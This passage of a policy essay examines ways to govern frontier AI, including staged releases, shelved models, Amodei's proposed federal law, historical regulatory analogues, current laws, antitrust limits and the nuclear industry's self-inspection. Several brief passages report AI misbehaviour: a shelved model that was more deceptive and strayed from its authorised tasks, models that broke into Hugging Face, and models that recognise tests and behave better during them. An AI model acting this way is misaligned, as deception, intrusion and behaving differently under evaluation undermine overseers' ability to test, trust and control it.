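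Drugs also stay the same, so evidence about a pill from 2020 still applies today. But OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. By the time enough reports had come in about one version, most people would be using another. And a drug mostly harms the person who takes it, who can then report the harm, while an AI agent can harm strangers who don't know it was involved.

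### Releasing a model in stages

Developers have the best chance of preventing harm before the next release, because the later steps are slow for hosted models and mostly impossible for open-weight ones. One method is staged release, in which a developer gradually gives more users access while watching for harm.

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried that people would use it to write fake news, spam and abuse. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by today's standards. OpenAI published only the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions,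 but it could not have kept GPT-2 out of circulation for much longer. OpenAI also couldn't take back any version once it had published the weights.

Staged release works better with a hosted model because the developer can stop at any point or go back. It can also give one group a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company offered early access to people who defend computer systems, instead of releasing the model generally, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders* (2026). This was meant to let them fix the flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. Such a head start doesn't last long. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four to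 seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

### Removing a dangerous skill before release

Moonshot tried another form of prevention with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before publishing the weights. It released the model through its own apps on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Until the weights were out, Moonshot could still withdraw the model because it was hosted.

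On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Most of the model's hacking skill seems to come from general programming ability, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

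The cut was still worth making. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, so the cut did not stop it from competing. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, thinks Moonshot's frank account of the reduction is unusual for a product launch. Removing knowledge is also probably more durable than training a model to refuse, because anyone who wants the skill back has to teach it again. But attackers can more easily use a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which by Moonshot's count already solved 85.7% of the tasks.

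### Holding models back

Developers of hosted models have also delayed or cancelled releases. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

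Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public from that model's faults, at some cost in sales, but withholding a model from release doesn't remove the risk if the company keeps using it internally. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The company has since deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

Anthropic has acted at an earlier stage of development. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted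 the delay.

Security work matters for every step after release. If thieves copied the weights of a hosted model, they would have something much like an open-weight model. Anthropic could still switch off its own service, but it could not contain, repair or withdraw the stolen copies.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) was less impressed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for, estimates that the delay will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The figure is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

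A six-week delay can be a real sacrifice for Anthropic and still postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days, so its main value must come from what the company does with the time. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal, that could be worth more than the postponement.

Lifland thinks more of another measure in Amodei's essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop better ones. Using its own model, Lifland's group estimates that keeping this up while AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.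 These waits have more effect because they slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. The figures are very uncertain, and the group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, but its reasoning about where to apply a delay seems sound.

### Withholding a discovery

Sometimes the risk is a discovery made with a model. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the announcement, did not name the algorithms, and are withholding their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

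Coordinated disclosure is harder when the weakness is in an algorithm's mathematics, because no single maker can fix it. Everyone who uses the algorithm has to switch to a different one, which can take years. The companies say that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected. Both now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027.

Withholding the methods gives everyone else some time to switch too, but nobody knows how much. Leo Szilard could not keep the nuclear chain reaction secret for long, because other physicists thought of it independently. Two AI companies have separately found weaknesses in cryptography, and everyone else now knows from their announcement that there are weaknesses to find. A third company could repeat the work with its own model and might not tell anyone.

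## Which public rules turned warnings into protection, and would they work for AI?

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods for attacking cryptography, but only a rule that binds every developer could make a third company do the same. Governments, insurers and engineers have turned earlier warnings into such rules in at least six ways. Each way worked under a particular condition, and AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

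### Six instruments

| Instrument | Where it worked | What it depended on | Does AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on funding | NIH guidelines on gene splicing, 1976 | One public body paid for most of the work | No, because investors and customers pay |
| Inspection and licensing | Steamboat act, 1852 | A test that exposed weak boilers | Partly: tests find dangerous skills but cannot show that a model is safe |
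| Liability and insurance | British boiler insurers | Many similar accidents with traceable causes | Only for common, visible harms |
| Technical standards | National Electrical Code, 1897 | Engineers knew what safe wiring looked like | For computer security, but not yet for alignment |
| Control of a chokepoint | Enriched uranium | Nobody could do without the scarce input | For training frontier models, but not for using copies |
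| Treaties | Test ban, 1963; Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Outsiders could detect cheating, or producers had substitutes to sell | Not yet |

Inspection matters most here because nearly every proposal for AI includes testing. A boiler that survived one and a half times its working pressure was unlikely to burst at its ordinary pressure the next day. Drug regulators have a comparable test in the clinical trial, but nobody has an equivalent for AI. Evaluators can show that a model can break into a computer, but seeing no sign that it will do so unasked is only weak evidence that it won't. A boiler also behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but developers have reported since 2025 that their models sometimes recognise a test, and the models may behave better during one.

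Nuclear power shows the limits of insurance. In the 1950s American insurers would offer only about $60 million of cover for a reactor accident, far less than a bad one could cost. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the total. Insurers could price the risk of burst boilers because they had seen hundreds of them, but they had never seen a serious accident at a commercial reactor. They could similarly learn to price the risk of AI agents deleting customers' files, and refuse to cover careless developers, but they could not price the loss of control over a model more capable than its makers.

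Advanced chips are the best chokepoint for controlling AI, because few companies can make them and the United States already restricts their export to China. But developers need fewer chips each year to build a model of a given ability, whereas uranium is still hard to enrich after eighty years. Despite the export controls, Chinese companies have published models only months behind the best American ones.

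A treaty on AI would need a way to check what happens inside other countries' data centres. The United States and China have made a much smaller start. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the move.

### Which technology is AI like?

AI ranges from spelling correction to agents that attack computers, so one set of rules is unlikely to suit all of it. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared four earlier technologies and asked what governments could learn from their histories about three kinds of AI.

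| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kind of AI it matches | Dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor | Nearly harmless | Dangerous but cheap (as an example to avoid) | Dangerous but cheap |

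The "no" on military uses of genetic engineering reflects policy around the time of the Asilomar conference in 1975. Even then it was wrong about the Soviet Union, which was secretly developing biological weapons.

If AI is dangerous and expensive, Vermeer suggests an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would share the benefits of AI with countries that agreed not to build their own infrastructure for developing it. If AI is nearly harmless, governments could leave it to private standards bodies, as the United States did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap, he advises governments to build agreement among researchers, as the biologists did, and to be wary of rules that depend on stopping people from copying software or model weights. The failure of encryption controls supports that advice.

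These matches are sensible, but the category that a model's abilities fit into can change. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, yet within months someone may publish an open-weight model that does much the same things. Rules borrowed from nuclear technology could delay that release, but governments would still need a plan for what to do after it.

The biologists' example doesn't help much with that plan. As Vermeer points out, they were a small community that agreed on the risks, and they worked with cell cultures and patients, which existing law could already regulate. A criminal who has downloaded a model isn't part of a community like that. None of the four cases shows how to control a dangerous technology that anyone can copy.

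Vermeer also concluded that a moratorium on AI would probably fail unless people agreed about the risks, though a frightening incident might change that. In 2024 he thought descriptions of an AI catastrophe were too vague to support such agreement. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was far from a catastrophe, but it made one part of the danger more concrete.

### Technologies that people held back

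A rule is tested only when someone badly wants to break it, so the research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but did not. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes three.

Caution has held back some potentially valuable technologies. Geoengineering could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent $1–10 trillion of damage, but climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had approval. AI Impacts' *Incentivized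 technologies not pursued* estimates that 100,000 to a million people died because of that caution.

Much of the protection came from social disapproval. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked its existence, not just a fine. Regulators also had a reason to be strict, because people blame them for approving something harmful and seldom thank them for approving something useful. Restrictions then reinforced themselves, because companies that built few reactors did not learn to build them more cheaply.

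These cases show that rules can hold even when breaking them would bring very large benefits, but not that the rules will be wise. If the estimates are roughly right, caution about vaccine trials led to a great many deaths.

A further weakness, according to AI Impacts, is that nobody knows who could have collected the benefits. A cooler planet would help everyone, but no company could charge everyone for it, whereas AI developers expect to make a great deal of money. Nuclear risk grows in proportion to the number of reactors, but a single AI model might endanger the whole world, so a rule that works as well as the nuclear ones might still not be enough.

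The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists many more abandoned technologies in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), including weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust", a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that countries built. When a government drops a project because of its dangers, people may later assume that the project would never have worked.

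The point about memory is fair, but most of these technologies had substitutes or few eager builders. A country with ordinary hydrogen bombs hardly needed a gigantic one, and long-range missiles did the job of a nuclear-powered bomber. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are the best evidence on the list because nuclear weapons have no substitute, although many of the countries that gave up their programmes had a nuclear-armed ally. Maas accepts that AI lacks some features that made restraint easier. Several abandoned projects would have taken years to produce anything useful, whereas AI developers have something to sell at every stage.

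Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, objects to using comparisons with general-purpose technologies to judge whether AI can be restrained. Individual tinkerers developed printing and electricity, while a handful of very large companies build frontier AI. That should make AI easier to restrain in one way, because governments would have fewer builders to watch.

Harrison instead studied protests against technologies such as nuclear weapons and genetically modified crops. Harrison estimates that protests raised the chance of Europe's unofficial moratorium on modified crops in the late 1990s by 30 to 50 percentage points. This is a guess based on a few hours' reading about each case, and Harrison has taken part in AI protests. Europeans also had ordinary crops as an alternative. But the point about the number of builders is sound, at least until one of them publishes its model's weights.

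### What the law already requires

Three laws now apply to frontier models, or soon will.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties for the largest developers | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect weights, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | Similar to California's |
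| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The European law is the strongest. It applies its strictest duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a voluntary code of practice gives companies two to fifteen days to report an incident, depending on how serious it is. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though such an order would do little about an open-weight model.

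The two state laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. A million-dollar penalty is small for a company that earns billions, so its power to deter depends largely on embarrassment. In December 2025, Donald Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much these laws leave out. In California, losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that reveals a greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in injured nobody. The European act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. California does ask large developers for regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.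 But lawmakers wrote most of these rules with released products in mind, and the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

### Protecting employees who report dangers

Employees are often the only people who could tell the public about such an incident. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but training a dangerous model may not be illegal. Staff who signed the open letter of June 2024 cited this as a reason they wanted new protection.

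California's law bars AI developers from punishing employees who work on the most serious risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers across the United States.

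California law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators. So this part of the law might not protect an employee who told METR about a danger, as Tomek Korbak says his job at OpenAI required. Lawmakers who want outside evaluators to work inside AI companies could fix this by adding such evaluators to the list.

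### What Washington has done

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. One, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence. The R Street Institute objects in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that the bill would give the government comprehensive control over advanced computing. But Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said in September that the companies were responsible for making AI safe.

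On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have a board committee make sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

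These are sensible checks, but no law enforces them. Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, much as steamboat owners paid their inspectors under the weak act of 1838.

### Amodei's proposed law

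The federal law that Amodei outlined on 30 November would go much further. According to the passages Lifland quotes, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a model's training, internal use or sale if the risk to the public was unacceptable, following a set procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Deutscher (2026) adds in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that auditors would also use simulated cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their weights.

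Because these rules apply from training onward, they would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Like the steamboat act of 1852, they give inspectors access and the power to act on what they find, but they lack the act's simple test.

In the most unusual part of his proposal, Amodei would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. People would then have time to look for a model's faults before it influenced the next. The wait is meant to draw a line between two uses of AI. He has no objection to companies using it for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, as they have for years. But he thinks no company should let a model build its successor, which could build another, without any person taking part or understanding the process.

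Depending on how "significantly" is interpreted, a company that improved its models in many small steps might never have to wait. When Lifland's group estimated the delay, it assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement, and it called that assumption generous.

Amodei does not want the law to replace other protections. He would let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and he would not let compliance with the law shield a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but he thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small.

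Lifland supports the tests, the evaluators and the power to block, but thinks they fall well short. He doubts that anyone is only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, so he wants a slowdown of many years. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, the two countries would have to agree to slow down. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Their main disagreement, which no law can settle, is about how hard alignment is.

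Lifland would also rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that become too capable for their safeguards. One clear advantage of his approach is that inspectors could measure computing power, whereas experts will argue over whether a safeguard is good enough.

Other critics object to who is asking for regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that competition makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The November proposals partly answer this, because a government would make the final decision. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic but overlooks OpenAI, which published a similar post within hours. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's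 president, called for limits on how far AI's intelligence exceeds people's and announced a delay to OpenAI's next flagship model.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals had differed more in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, while Anthropic's framework let the government block or reverse one. It also warned that most of what OpenAI's scheme needed, including qualified assessors and agreed thresholds, did not exist yet. Amodei's law would need much the same things, and passing it would not by itself create the expertise.

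Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which improves the chances of some federal law. But any bill has to survive Trump's veto, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so supporters would need many Republicans.

### Would a voluntary slowdown be legal?

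If Congress does nothing, the companies could try to agree on a pace themselves. In September a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked them to do that immediately, with independent checks. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who mostly worked for universities and were not selling competing products, the companies would risk breaking antitrust law. Rivals that agree to produce less, or to improve their products more slowly, may violate it, and customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses.

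Good intentions are not much of a legal defence for limiting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering could be dangerous. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled the ban illegal and rejected the argument that competition was dangerous.

Antitrust law has good reason to be strict. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment to reduce exhaust pollution, and the companies settled the case. An agreement to slow down can delay safety improvements as easily as dangerous technology, and outsiders may struggle to tell which it is delaying.

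On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The claim looks weak if public statements are the only evidence, because American law generally protects companies that ask the government for new rules, even when they ask together. A private promise to delay particular models would be much riskier.

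Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Saunders (2026) wrote in *AIPolitics 29* that Congress already had a suitable bill, but that House leaders were holding a vote on AI's electricity costs instead.

Regulators could publish guidance on what companies may discuss without needing a new law, and this could work well for sharing information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that exchanging technical details of cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law, and regulators could say the same about dangerous behaviour in AI models. But guidance does not change the law, so it offers little protection to companies that agree to delay their products. If Congress set the pace instead, companies would avoid this problem because they would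 be obeying a law rather than conspiring.

### The nuclear operators' example

An industry body that inspects its members' safety raises fewer antitrust worries, because it does not have to limit what they sell. In October 2026, Bhardwaj argued in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies should learn from the nuclear industry. He wrote that the companies are hostages of one another, because one company's recklessness can push the others to follow, and that they need to act before they lose credibility.

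After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear operators realised that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced staff, including some from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to less than one by the late 1990s, though stricter government regulation and better equipment also contributed.

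The institute also needed a regulator behind it. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes what happened at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in his 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*. The institute had criticised the plant for years, with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing letter about the company's management, and its top executives soon left.

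The White House accord gives AI companies the regular meetings, but not the inspectors from rival companies or a regulator that can shut them down. Nuclear operators also found it easier to admit inspectors from other operators, because most sold electricity in separate areas and didn't compete for customers. An Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI would see what a competitor most wants to know. Independent evaluators could inspect the companies instead, if every company had to admit them.
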